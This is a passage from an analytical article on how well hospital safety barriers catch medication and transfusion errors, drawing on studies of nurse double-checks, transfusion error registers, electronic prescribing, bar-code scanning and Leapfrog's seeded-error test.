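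Among doses that required a double-check, the observers found 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did the check and 71 per 100 when they did not. These are errors left after any check, so an effective check should have lowered the rate. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This result is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the 95% catch rate that ISMP's worked examples assume, which would have cut 71 errors per 100 doses to about 4, unless the doses that nurses failed to double-check were much less prone to error to begin with. Some errors may also have happened after the check, for instance when a nurse injected a drug too fast.

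The result is different for 1,577 doses of drugs such as vitamins, creams and oral antibiotics, for which a double-check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of these doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times those for the doses they didn't double-check (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so independence can't explain the lower odds. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have asked for the check because they are unsure. Inexperienced nurses requested more optional checks, which fits this idea. But nurses also did more of them when they weren't handling other tasks at the same time, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer mistakes anyway. The researchers adjusted for this, but probably not for everything that affects how hurried a nurse is.

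Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year, for mandatory checks with no demonstrable effect on errors. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to tell whether independent checks would do better.

Research elsewhere does not settle whether double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found thirteen studies of very uneven quality, ten of them observational. In one of the better studies, observers watched 32 nurses give 1,058 doses on four adult wards in Finland. The odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked (odds ratio 0.44, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72). The study did not define a double-check, so it is hard to tell whether or how the Finnish nurses' checks differed from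 those in Sydney.

A cancer centre in Singapore dropped mandatory double-checks after staff came to see them as a "ritualistic chant". It recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. But those counts come from incident reports, and where staff report one error in several hundred, a drop that small is almost no evidence of how the checks affected errors.

### Errors that reviewers and observers miss

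Nurses who know they are being watched may take more care and follow the rules more closely. If so, the true error rates are higher than the observed ones, and nurses double-check less often on ordinary days. The Sydney observers probably reduced this effect by spending weeks on the wards before they began recording and then staying for over five months, since few people can keep up extra care for that long. The lack of independent checks is more striking because the nurses knew that observers were there.

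Observers also sometimes have to intercept errors themselves. The Sydney team had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error. That is the only defensible rule, but it means an observer could turn an error that would have harmed a child into an intercepted one. The observers worked only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., so their rates do not cover nights, when fewer staff may be around to check.

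Unlike observers, chart reviewers can cover every hour of a patient's stay, but they see only what somebody wrote down. Leape and colleagues estimated that their patients in Boston received about 700,000 doses, so their 126 dangerous administration errors amount to about 2 per 10,000 doses. The Sydney observers found clinically important errors in 10.2% of doses at the teaching hospitals, or about 1,000 per 10,000. Differences in definition must explain some of this 500-fold gap, but its size also suggests that charts and interviews miss most errors at the bedside. The Boston rate of 2% for intercepted administration errors is therefore uncertain, because it leaves out both the wrong doses that nobody noticed and the wrong vials that a nurse picked up and put back.

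Comparing two imperfect methods gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. In a study of 1,006 hospital admissions, reviewers of case notes found 303 patient safety incidents and the reporting system contained 54. Together they covered 324 different incidents, so 33 appeared in both, which means reviewers found 61% of the reported incidents. If the reviewers were equally good at finding unreported incidents, the true total was about 303 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 496, and both methods missed about 170. This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the methods are independent. If incidents that staff report are also more likely to be clearly documented in the notes, the true total is higher.

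Reviewers who find an error must still judge how much harm it could have done, which they cannot establish from charts or observation. Observers in the double-checking study agreed well on what they saw, with kappa values above 0.76 for the type of check and above 0.83 for the strength of the drug, but a single reviewer rated severity. Comparing severity across studies is harder still. In 65 studies of prescribing errors in hospitals, the median error rate was 7% of orders. Three-quarters of the studies also rated severity, but their methods differed too much for the results to be compared.

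In the two Australian audits, researchers rated 4% of the prescribing errors in the teaching hospitals as clinically important and 20% of those in the children's hospitals as potentially serious. Children may be more vulnerable, or the second audit may have used a lower threshold. The threshold also affects how reliable the barriers appear. If staff spot glaring overdoses more readily than subtle ones, a reviewer who counts only the glaring ones will find a higher interception rate on the same ward than one who counts both.

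## Blood transfusion registers, where the role of chance can be calculated

The main danger of transfusing the wrong unit of red cells is that its ABO group may be incompatible with the patient's. We can use the frequencies of the blood groups to calculate what share of mix-ups would be harmless by chance, and what share a laboratory could not detect. Canada and the UK keep registers of transfusion errors, including errors staff caught in time, so we can compare the calculation with real reports.

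### From the sample tube to the bedside

When a doctor orders blood, someone on the ward takes a sample from the patient and labels the tube. The laboratory tests the sample's blood group, compares the result with any earlier one on file, chooses a suitable unit of blood and labels it for the patient. A porter or nurse then collects the unit from a refrigerator. At the bedside, a nurse compares the details on the unit with the patient's wristband before starting the transfusion.

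The bedside check can catch a unit of blood meant for another patient. Hughes and Poles, who analyse near misses for the UK's Serious Hazards of Transfusion scheme (SHOT), describe a distracted porter who mixed up two patients with the same name, one of group A and the other of group B. The nurses at the bedside saw that the date of birth and identification number on the unit did not match the wristband, and returned it.

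The same check cannot catch wrong blood in tube, an error in which a blood sample is labelled with another person's name. Suppose a nurse draws blood from Mr Brown, who is group A, and writes Mr Green's name on the tube. Mr Green is group O. The laboratory correctly finds group A and issues a group A unit for Mr Green. The name on the unit matches his wristband, so the bedside check reveals no problem and the nurse starts a transfusion that could kill him. The laboratory has the best chance of stopping this error, if it holds an earlier result showing that Mr Green is group O.

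### The odds that a wrong unit is compatible

Red cells can carry A antigens, B antigens, both or neither, and people have antibodies against the ones they lack. The NHS explains that a group B patient's antibodies attack transfused group A cells. Group O cells carry neither antigen, so they are ABO-compatible with any patient. Group AB patients have neither antibody, so they can receive red cells of any ABO group.

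According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Blood types*, 50% of its donors are group O, 36% are A, 11% are B and 3% are AB. If a patient receives red cells matched to another randomly chosen person, the possible results, as shares of all such swaps, are as follows.

| Patient's group | Same group | Different but compatible | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| A | 13.0% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
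| B | 1.2% | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| AB | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| All patients | 39% | 26% | 34% |

The chance that two random people share a group is 0.50² + 0.36² + 0.11² + 0.03² ≈ 39%. The chance of an incompatible transfusion is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.14 + 0.11 × 0.39 ≈ 34%. About two swaps in three would therefore be compatible even if every barrier failed. Donors are not a perfect sample of patients, but using the NHS figure of about 48% for group O in the UK population would hardly change the result.

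Incompatible blood does not always cause serious harm either. The SHOT data that ISBT published for 2017 to 2022 include 21 ABO-incompatible red-cell transfusions, of which two led to death and four to major illness, or 29% in total. A random swap that reached the patient would therefore have about a 10% chance (0.34 × 0.29) of causing serious harm through ABO incompatibility. The true figure may be lower, because hospitals are more likely to notice an incompatible transfusion when the patient becomes very ill.

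### Canada's register in 2022 and 2024

Canada's Transfusion Error Surveillance System covers hospitals in four provinces and about 16% of the country's transfusion activity. It uses the same four results as CDC's scheme, with "discovery" in place of "recovery". The figures below come from two Public Health Agency of Canada reports, *Transfusion Error Surveillance System (TESS), 2022* (2023) and *Transfusion and transplantation-related adverse events* (2026), the second of which covers 2024.

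| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 9,746 | 10,331 |
| Near misses | 8,959 (91.9%) | 9,362 (90.6%) |
| – planned discovery | 8,879 | 9,289 |
| – unplanned discovery | 80 | 73 |
| Actual events | 787 (8.1%) | 969 (9.4%) |
| – no harm | 784 | 953 |
| – harm | 3 | 16 |

Errors with harm rose from 3 in 2022 to 16 in 2024, but 2022 seems to have been an unusually good year. In the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Transfusion Error Surveillance System (TESS)* (2021), which covers 2012 to 2016, 67 of 2,669 actual events (2.5%) caused harm, compared with 0.4% in 2022 and 1.7% in 2024.

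In this register, "actual event" covers errors that reached the patient "or caused an impact", and a delay counts as an impact. Of the 2,669 actual events in 2012 to 2016, 66% were delayed transfusions and 11% were cases of lost traceability, a failure of record-keeping. In only 593 did the hospital record that the patient had received a product without reacting to it, had reacted to one, or had received the wrong dose. The 2024 figures therefore don't show that hospitals intercepted 91% of their errors, or that luck protected nearly all the other patients.

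The totals can be misleading. For example, nearly half of the errors in requests to pick up blood (791 of 1,707) were actual events, by far the highest share at any step, but 785 of the 791 were delays. If a laboratory rejects an incomplete request and the patient waits an extra hour, the register can count an actual event even though the barrier kept the wrong blood from the patient.

The near misses include many errors that could never have led to a wrong transfusion. The most common error in those five years was taking an unnecessary blood sample, which accounted for 8,847 cases, or 17% of all errors. Hospitals rated 80% of all errors as having low potential severity.

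The ABO calculation also accounts for little of the harm. The register attributes only one of the 67 harmful cases to ABO incompatibility. In 45 of them, the patient's circulation was overloaded with fluid, often after an inappropriate order, which can happen even when the blood group is compatible.

### Does 99% planned discovery mean that the barriers work?

In 2024, standard processes caught 99.2% of the near misses, and only 0.8% were caught by chance. These figures leave out every error that nobody discovered, so they may understate how much hospitals depend on luck to stop errors. If a laboratory checks all its samples and wards check little, standard processes will account for most of the near misses in the register, however many errors go unnoticed on the wards.

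The older Canadian data fit this explanation. From 2012 to 2016, 68% of the errors arose in clinical areas such as wards and operating rooms, but transfusion services discovered 95% of all errors. They found 94% of those that arose in clinical areas, while clinical staff found fewer than 6%. The Public Health Agency of Canada judged clinical areas less effective at reporting errors and warned that the register may undercount mistakes at the bedside. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong unit and returns it may not fill in a form, whereas laboratory staff record rejected samples as part of their work.

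The US register uses the same categories. *Transfusion-related errors and associated adverse reactions and blood product wastage*, by Chavez Ortiz, Griffin and colleagues, reports that standard processes discovered 7,898 of 8,780 near misses (90%) from 2014 to 2022. The other 10% were discovered by chance, about twelve times the Canadian share. This difference is more likely to come from selective reporting than from luck playing a much larger part in American hospitals. The US hospitals submitted detailed reports for only 15% of their errors and may have chosen the more unusual ones.

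The distinction between planned and unplanned discovery is more useful for comparing steps within one register. In Canada from 2012 to 2016, 0.4% of near misses in sample collection were discovered by chance. In product selection, where laboratory staff choose the unit, 16 of 88 near misses (18%) were discovered by chance, and another 45 errors became actual events. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital would do better to add a check on selection than to be reassured by the overall figure of 99%.

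### Wrong blood in tube in the UK

SHOT received 992 reports of wrong blood in tube in 2025, the most in any year and 72% of all its near misses. *Near Miss*, by Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, lists when staff discovered the errors.

| Point of detection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Before the laboratory booked the sample in | 73 |
| After booking in, before testing | 42 |
| During testing | 329 |
| When authorising the results | 475 |
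| After testing | 49 |
| Other | 24 |

The laboratory's testing and authorisation steps caught the error in 81% of cases. Clinical staff recognised the error and contacted the laboratory in 165 cases (17%). Some errors were caught long after they were made. In 58 cases, the wrong sample was the earlier one already on file, which often came to light when the laboratory asked for a second sample. One of these earlier samples dated from 2009.

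Hospitals stated both blood groups in 719 reports. In 336 of these (47%), the patient could have received ABO-incompatible red cells. That is well above the 34% expected from random swaps. SHOT's *Near Miss* (2024) gives a similar figure for the 2023 reports, 48% (256 of 536).

Laboratories are much more likely to discover a swap when the two people have different blood groups, so the reported cases are not a random sample of swaps. When two group O patients have their samples exchanged, the ABO result still matches the record and does not reveal the swap. If laboratories discovered only swaps between different ABO groups, the incompatible share would be 34 ÷ 61, or about 57%.

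The observed 47% lies between these two figures, probably in large part because laboratories also compare RhD type, the "positive" or "negative" in a blood group. Two people drawn at random from the UK's donors match in both ABO and RhD about 24% of the time. If laboratories missed every swap between people who match in both and found all the others, 34 ÷ 76 ≈ 45% of the discovered cases would be incompatible, and the two people would share an ABO group in 20% of the discovered cases. In the 2025 reports, they shared one in 140 of 719 cases, or 19%.

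The calculation agrees with the data more closely than its assumptions justify. Ward staff discover some swaps without any blood test, and many patients have no earlier record. Some mix-ups also involve relatives, who share blood groups more often than two random people do. In 48 of the 2025 cases, staff confused a mother's blood with blood from the umbilical cord. Still, the calculation accounts for most of the difference between 34% and 47% without assuming that staff are especially likely to mix up incompatible patients.

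### Estimating the swaps that nobody notices

Transfusion specialists call a swap "silent" when the sample happens to be compatible with the patient and the laboratory has no other clue that it is wrong. Blood Matters' *STIR Bulletin 10* (2023), from the Australian state of Victoria, describes a silent swap that led to a transfusion. A nurse covering for a colleague on a break found one patient's labels on another patient's record. She realised that the sample might carry the wrong name and that the patient named on it was already receiving blood. Staff stopped the transfusion. Both patients had the same blood group, so no barrier had caught the error, and it was discovered only because the nurse saw the labels.

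Dzik, Murphy and colleagues (2003), in *An international study of the performance of sample collection from patients*, corrected for such cases. They collected results from more than 690,000 samples at 62 hospitals and counted those whose blood group differed from the one on file. They then allowed for samples with no earlier result to compare, and for swaps between people of the same ABO group. In general form, the correction is

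true swaps = mismatches found ÷ (share of samples with an earlier result × chance that the groups differ)

Suppose a laboratory finds 18 mismatches in 100,000 samples, and 60% of the samples come from patients with an earlier result. Using the UK's ABO frequencies, it would estimate 18 ÷ (0.60 × 0.61) ≈ 49 swaps, of which comparison with the record would have caught 37%. These figures are invented, but the resulting rate of about 1 in 2,000 samples is close to the median of 1 in 1,986 that Dzik and colleagues found. Their median leaves out Sweden and Finland, where national patient identification systems had made swaps too rare to estimate.

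This correction uses the frequencies of blood groups to estimate how many errors a barrier missed, so it does not depend on anyone reporting them. It does require that swaps are close to random and that the earlier results are correct. Elsewhere in hospitals, researchers have had to follow nurses or read charts to count missed errors.

If the laboratory has a correct earlier ABO result for the patient, comparing the new result with it misses only swaps between people of the same ABO group, which cannot cause an ABO-incompatible transfusion. The comparison can therefore miss 39% of the errors and still stop every one that could cause such a transfusion, although the patient may have other antibodies that the wrong sample does not reveal. If the patient has no earlier result, the comparison stops no swaps, and about a third of them would lead to incompatible blood if the patient needed a transfusion.

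Laboratories may also stop some swaps without knowing it. According to Notify Library's *Sample Errors*, a badly labelled tube is about 40 times as likely as a properly labelled one to contain the wrong person's blood. When a laboratory rejects a tube for a missing date of birth, the tube may contain another patient's blood, but the laboratory records only a labelling error.

The same problem affects counts of wrong transfusions. Linden, Wagner and colleagues (2000), in *Transfusion errors in New York State*, analysed mandatory reports from 1990 to 1998 and found that 1 in 19,000 red-cell units had been wrongly administered. This is only the observed rate, because hospitals can easily miss a compatible unit given to the wrong patient. If they noticed only incompatible units, the true rate, calculated from UK blood-group frequencies, would be about 1 in 6,500. The true rate is probably between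 the two, since hospitals do discover some errors involving compatible units.

### The confirmatory second sample

For patients with no earlier record, many hospitals require a second sample, taken separately, before they give blood matched to the patient's group. The laboratory compares the two samples. If staff took the first from the wrong person, the second should reveal the error unless the two people have the same blood group.

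SHOT's *Near Miss* (2024) covers 890 UK reports of wrong blood in tube from 2022, of which 826 came from hospitals with a second-sample policy. It attributes the discovery of 317 of those 826 errors (38%) to the policy. *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors* (Dunbar and Kaufman, 2022) reports that in an international series of 331 errors from 2019 and 2020, second samples revealed only 11%, while comparison with older records revealed 46%. Neither the 38% nor the 11% is an interception rate, because both leave out errors that nobody found and both depend on how many patients needed a second sample.

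In 110 UK cases, the second sample was the wrong one. The policy had given staff another opportunity to make a mistake, and the laboratory recorded that mistake as an intercepted error. If all 110 are among the 317, the second sample exposed about 207 wrong first samples. A hospital that introduces the policy should expect more reports of wrong blood in tube even if its staff become no more careless and its patients are safer.

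The check works only if the two samples are independent. Suppose each sample has a 1 in 1,986 chance of coming from the wrong person. If the errors were independent, both samples would be wrong in about 1 in 4 million pairs. Now suppose staff fill both tubes from a single needle puncture in 1% of pairs. One mistake about the patient's identity would then make both tubes wrong. This would happen in about 1 in 200,000 pairs, 20 times as often as with independent errors. The two results would also agree, because both tubes would contain the same person's blood.

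ISBT describes a case in which an emergency department doctor identified a patient by the wrong bed number and took both samples from somebody else in one puncture. The doctor labelled one tube, and a nurse labelled the other. Both tubes tested as group AB, RhD positive, so the confirmatory check would have passed. The laboratory caught the error only because it had an older record showing that the patient was group O, RhD negative.

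Electronic identification, in which staff scan the patient's wristband and print the label at the bedside, is meant to prevent the error from occurring. Guidelines in the US and UK allow hospitals that use it to omit the second sample. But in 43 of the 260 errors with enough information to assess, Dunbar and Kaufman found that staff had skipped the electronic system or used it wrongly, for instance by scanning a wristband that was not on the patient. They suggest that hospitals may want to keep the second sample.

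### 37 incompatible transfusions and 2,949 near misses

From 2016 to 2025, hospitals reported 37 ABO-incompatible red-cell transfusions to SHOT and 2,949 near misses that could have led to one. Narayan, Hughes and Poles, in their overview of the 2025 data, present these numbers as an iceberg, with the transfusions above the water and the near misses below it. Near misses make up 98.8% of the total, which is the apparent interception rate.

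The near misses and the incompatible transfusions mostly began at different steps. Most of the near misses were wrong-blood-in-tube errors, which happen when staff take the sample. Of the 44 incompatible red-cell transfusions from 2015 to 2025, 37 began when staff collected the unit or gave it to the patient. At most 7 began at any other step, including sampling.

In the 2025 figures, near misses that could have led to an incompatible transfusion include 336 sample errors, 17 errors in collecting or giving blood, and 3 laboratory errors. All five incompatible red-cell transfusions came from clinical errors, and Narayan and colleagues identify collection and administration as the weak points. The apparent interception rate for these two steps is therefore roughly 77% (17 of 22). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 92%, and nurses probably catch many such errors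 without reporting them. Even so, pooling all the steps gives a rate of 99%, which hides the lower rate at the steps where patients still receive the wrong blood.

The bedside check is the last barrier against these errors, and it sometimes fails after other checks have failed. In 87% of bedside-check failures, staff could have caught an earlier mistake, according to Notify Library's *Blood Issue and Administration Errors*. In the rest, the only mistake happened at the bedside. Staff may check the unit against a form away from the patient, or find the wristband missing or hidden under surgical drapes.

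The 2,949 also includes cases in which the patient might never have received blood. For example, hospitals routinely test the blood groups of pregnant women, and 100 of the 992 wrong samples in 2025 came from antenatal clinics. These errors are worth investigating, but many of these patients would have been safe because they did not need a transfusion.

### Does a falling no-harm share mean weaker barriers?

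SHOT also tracks the share of reported errors that it classes as "no-harm" incidents. In 2025 this was 49.6%, the lowest since 2010. Narayan and colleagues say that a higher share would indicate effective barriers and early detection, and they read the decline as a sign of persistent weaknesses. This reading is possible, since the share would have fallen to about 47% if 100 of the errors that staff caught in 2025 had got through.

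However, the measure combines near misses with "right blood, right patient" errors, in which the patient received the intended blood despite a mistake such as a wrong detail on the label. The 49.6% is about 1,666 of 3,358 errors. Near misses account for 1,370, which leaves roughly 296 errors in which the transfusion went ahead. If hospitals had reported another 100 of these, the share would have risen to 51%, even though no more errors had been intercepted.

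SHOT calls the remaining half "potential patient-harm" incidents, so they include transfusions of a wrong unit that happened to be compatible, even if the patient felt nothing. The no-harm share therefore does not measure the proportion of errors that staff intercepted or of patients who escaped injury.

Better prevention would also lower the no-harm share. If electronic labelling halved the 992 cases of wrong blood in tube and nothing else changed, the share would fall from 49.6% to 41%, its worst level yet, even though fewer patients would be at risk. Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when "right blood, right patient" near misses fell from 125 to 65. Hughes and Poles say only that such falls must translate into less harm. The reports cannot show whether staff made fewer of these mistakes, caught fewer or reported fewer.

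Counts of incompatible transfusions give little support to the claim that barriers are weakening. Hospitals reported 32 incompatible red-cell transfusions in the nine years to 2024, an average of 3.6 a year, and 5 in 2025. That difference could easily arise by chance, and Narayan and colleagues themselves write that the overall picture did not worsen in 2025. These counts depend less on how readily staff report near misses, but there are only about four cases a year, so a real weakening of the barriers could go unnoticed for a long time.

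## Experiments that add a safeguard or feed it known errors

Incident reports and registers cover only errors that happen to occur and come to light. In an experiment, researchers can add a safeguard and compare the errors that reach patients with and without it, or send the safeguard a known set of made-up errors and count how many it stops.

### Two ways to test a barrier

Suppose observers find that 10 in every 1,000 doses reach patients with an error on wards without a bar-code scanner, and 6 in every 1,000 on wards with one. If the wards are otherwise alike, the scanner's interception rate is

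r = 1 − (rate with the barrier ÷ rate without it) = 1 − 6 ÷ 10 = 40%.

Catches often leave no trace, but the formula doesn't require anyone to count the errors that the scanner caught. It works only if the same number of errors reach the scanner's place in the process in both groups, and if everyone else checks as carefully as before. The second condition can easily fail. In the focus groups of *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital thought that scanning saved time, for example by replacing a colleague's manual double-check. A comparison at such a hospital would measure the net effect of adding the scanner and losing the double-check, which is what matters to patients but isn't the rate at which the scanner itself catches errors.

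A seeded-error test measures the barrier more directly. If testers send 50 dangerous orders and the barrier stops 33, its interception rate for those orders is 66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 78%. Reporting habits don't affect the result, and neither does a patient's luck in escaping harm, because the patients are fictitious. But made-up errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, and people may behave differently when they know about the test.

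### Computerised ordering in Boston

In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates and colleagues tested an added safeguard at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They counted errors on six units over six months before the hospital introduced computerised drug ordering, and again over nine months once doctors were using it. Their main outcome was the number of serious errors that nobody intercepted, whether or not the patient came to harm.

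| Errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the patient and caused injury | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% (p = 0.37) |
| Reached the patient, could have caused injury but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% (p = 0.002) |
| Both together (main outcome) | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% (p = 0.01) |

This outcome measures a barrier's effect better than a count of all errors would. When a pharmacist catches a wrong order, the doctor has still made an error, so her catch would not lower that count. The count would also include many trivial errors. Harm alone is a poor outcome too, since injuries are rare and depend on more than the barrier. If Bates and colleagues had counted only injuries, they would have found a drop of 17%, which could easily be due to chance.

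Still, the harmful errors in the main outcome fell much less than the harmless ones. Before the change, 44% of the serious errors that reached patients injured them, and afterwards 80% did. If computerised ordering had removed both kinds of error in equal proportion, injuries would have fallen to about 2.1 per 1,000 patient-days instead of 3.88. There may have been too few injuries to measure the change well, or the computer may have been better at stopping the errors least likely to hurt anyone. The investigators may also have missed more of the harmless errors after the change, since an injury is harder to overlook.

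The 55% is therefore a reduction in dangerous errors that reached patients, and quoting it as a reduction in harm is a mistake. The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that grades hospitals on safety, seems to have made this mistake. In *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), it writes that computerised ordering can reduce "harm from prescriber errors" by as much as 55%. Its *Factsheet* (2026) cites Bates and colleagues for the same percentage but correctly describes it as a fall in errors.

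Nor is 55% an interception rate. A typed order can't be illegible, so the system prevented some errors as well as catching others, and the main outcome doesn't separate the two. Errors fell at every stage, including those after ordering. Clearer orders may have helped pharmacists and nurses too, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the hospital. (On half of the units, the hospital also changed the pharmacists' role as part of a team programme, which brought no additional benefit.)

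### A screen that produced intercepted errors

A later study by the same group (Bates, Teich and colleagues, 1999) shows how the number of intercepted errors can change when a hospital installs new software. Its table *Medication errors (other than missed dose errors)* compares a baseline period with three periods of computerised ordering. The figures here are for errors that could have injured a patient but did not.

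| | Baseline | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted, per 1,000 patient-days | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |
| Reached the patient, per 1,000 patient-days | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share intercepted | 77% (27 of 35) | 95% (82 of 86) | 99% (106 of 107) | 100% (1 of 1) |

Intercepted errors almost quadrupled because of orders for potassium chloride, a drug that can stop the heart in overdose. These orders accounted for 77 dose errors in the first period and 101 in the second. The hospital then revised its ordering screens for the drug, and those errors disappeared.

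Between baseline and the second period, the share of errors intercepted rose from 77% to 99%, partly because fewer errors reached patients and partly because doctors were making a new kind of mistake that staff nearly always caught. A good-catch programme would have recorded its best results during the period when the screen was most faulty. After the hospital fixed the screen, patients were safer, but the number of catches fell to one.

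The 1998 study's main outcome excludes intercepted errors, so it would not have been distorted in this way. But it also would not have revealed the potassium problem, even though staff were stopping about a hundred dangerous orders in a single period and one lapse could have killed somebody. A hospital needs to count the errors that reach patients to judge how well its barriers work, but it also needs to count intercepted errors to find out what keeps going wrong.

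### Later comparisons of electronic prescribing

A control group helps separate a safeguard's effect from the effects of other changes. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (2012) compared wards that introduced electronic prescribing with wards that did not. Serious prescribing errors fell by 44% on the wards with the new systems, from 0.25 to 0.14 per admission. On the control wards they fell by 17%, which was not statistically significant.

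Most of the difference came from procedural errors, such as incomplete orders, which dropped from 81 to 3 on the wards with the new systems. Serious clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, fell by about 23% on those wards, which might have looked like a benefit of the software if they had not also fallen by about 21% on the control wards. The systems seem to have been very good at making doctors complete orders but to have had little effect on whether the orders were right for the patient.

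*Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units*, a review of reviews, describes one group of five studies of computerised ordering. Errors fell in three of the studies and rose in two, probably because the software offered ready-made options that staff in those two sometimes bypassed or ignored.

### Bar codes and the ways around them

Bar-code scanning is closer to a pure check, so comparing results with and without it gives something closer to an interception rate. The best-known results come from Poon and colleagues in 2010, whose system combined bedside scanning with an electronic record of the drugs each patient was due. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* reports that such systems reduced non-timing administration errors by 41% and potential adverse drug events by 51%, and eliminated transcription errors. The electronic record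 eliminated the transcription errors because nobody had to copy orders by hand any more.

A drop of 41% is modest for a device that compares the drug and the patient with the order every time. One reason is that it can't detect an error in the order itself. Another is that nurses don't always scan as the designers intended. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* describes a 2008 study in which Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround with 31 causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes to their computer carts. Others carried drugs for several patients on one cart, all scanned in advance.

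With both of these workarounds, the computer can record a correct scan even though nobody has compared the drug with the patient in the bed. If a nurse scans Mrs Brown's bar code on the cart and then gives the tablets to Mrs Green, the log looks the same as if the nurse had scanned Mrs Brown's wristband. A hospital that judges its scanners by the share of doses with a completed scan will therefore count these unchecked doses as checked.

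As a hypothetical example, if scanning stops 60% of errors when nurses do it properly, and they do it properly for 70% of doses, it stops 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of errors overall. The true figure would be lower if nurses skip the scan mainly when they are rushed or a label won't scan, because they may also be most likely to pick up the wrong drug at those times.

The Leapfrog Group reports that 93% of the hospitals it graded met its bar-code standard in 2025, up from 47% in 2018. According to *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* in Becker's Hospital Review, the standard requires hospitals to follow procedures that ensure proper scanning and prevent harmful shortcuts. The standard addresses the right problem, but it measures how hospitals use scanners rather than how many errors the scanners stop.

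### Dangerous orders for fictitious patients

For computerised ordering, Leapfrog does run a seeded-error test. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah designed it, and almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024. The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The hospital downloads a list of 9 to 13 test patients and enters them into its ordering system, or into an exact copy of it, with their diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results.
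2. It then downloads the test orders. A doctor or other prescriber who regularly uses the system enters them and writes down any advice or warning that appears.
3. Staff copy these notes into an online form, and someone designated by the chief executive affirms that they are accurate.
4. The hospital gets its score at once.

The score is the share of dangerous orders that set off a correct warning. Most of the orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died, as Classen, Holmgren and colleagues explain in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020). They followed the results for ten years.

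| | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals tested | 157 | 1,812 |
| Average score | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as kidney function and diagnosis | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Best category: allergies | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Weakest category: drugs unsuitable for the diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Recent averages are about 75%, according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026). The trend is encouraging, but the tests before and after 2020 differ slightly. Leapfrog has since changed the scoring, and it dropped allergies from the test because nearly all hospitals did well on them.

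The average also depends on the mix of test orders. With the 2018 scores, a test with 80% allergy orders and 20% diagnosis orders would give 85%, and the reverse mix would give 46%. The 75% average is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous orders that trigger a warning on real wards.

Leapfrog's more widely quoted figure is the share of hospitals that meet its standard, which was 90% in 2025. To meet it, a hospital must enter at least 85% of its orders by computer, and the system must warn prescribers about at least 60% of the dangerous test orders, so a hospital can pass even if its system gives no warning for 4 in 10 of them. The average score and the share of hospitals that passed are easy to confuse because both were about 66% in 2018.

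In the 2015 survey of 1,750 hospitals, 13% of potentially fatal orders set off no warning, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE systems prevent some medication errors, but miss nearly 40%*.

A missed warning doesn't mean the order would have reached the patient. Leapfrog tells hospitals not to count advice that goes straight to a pharmacist, and Classen and colleagues think some hospitals leave certain errors, such as duplicate prescriptions, for pharmacists to catch. They object to this because the patients in the original cases were harmed even though a pharmacist had reviewed the orders. That is a good reason not to rely on pharmacists alone, but those cases were chosen because every barrier failed, so they can't show how often pharmacists catch errors.

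### The same product in different hospitals

Co and colleagues used the test to measure how much protection a safeguard loses between the product as sold and the product as hospitals use it. They studied Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that triggers warnings in hospitals' ordering systems. (Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells it.) They ran one version of the test on Medi-Span with every alert switched on and compared the result with the scores of hospitals that had installed it.

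| Type of dangerous order | All alerts on | Hospitals' average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route, such as injection into the spine | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24% to 100%. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of this variation, and Co and colleagues point instead to the hospitals' own choices about which alerts to use. In 2024, the 16 hospitals of one healthcare system scored between 26% and 89%, although they all used the same record system and drug database.

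The exception is the wrong-route row, where the hospitals did much better than the product. Many hospitals remove dangerous routes from the menu. For example, some let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only into a vein, so nobody can order it into the spine by mistake. This prevents the error instead of intercepting it, and adds no alert for doctors to read.

### Can hospitals prepare for the test?

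Hospitals have a reason to do so because the result counts towards the letter grade Leapfrog publishes. They can also take a practice test first, with one order from each of the eight categories.

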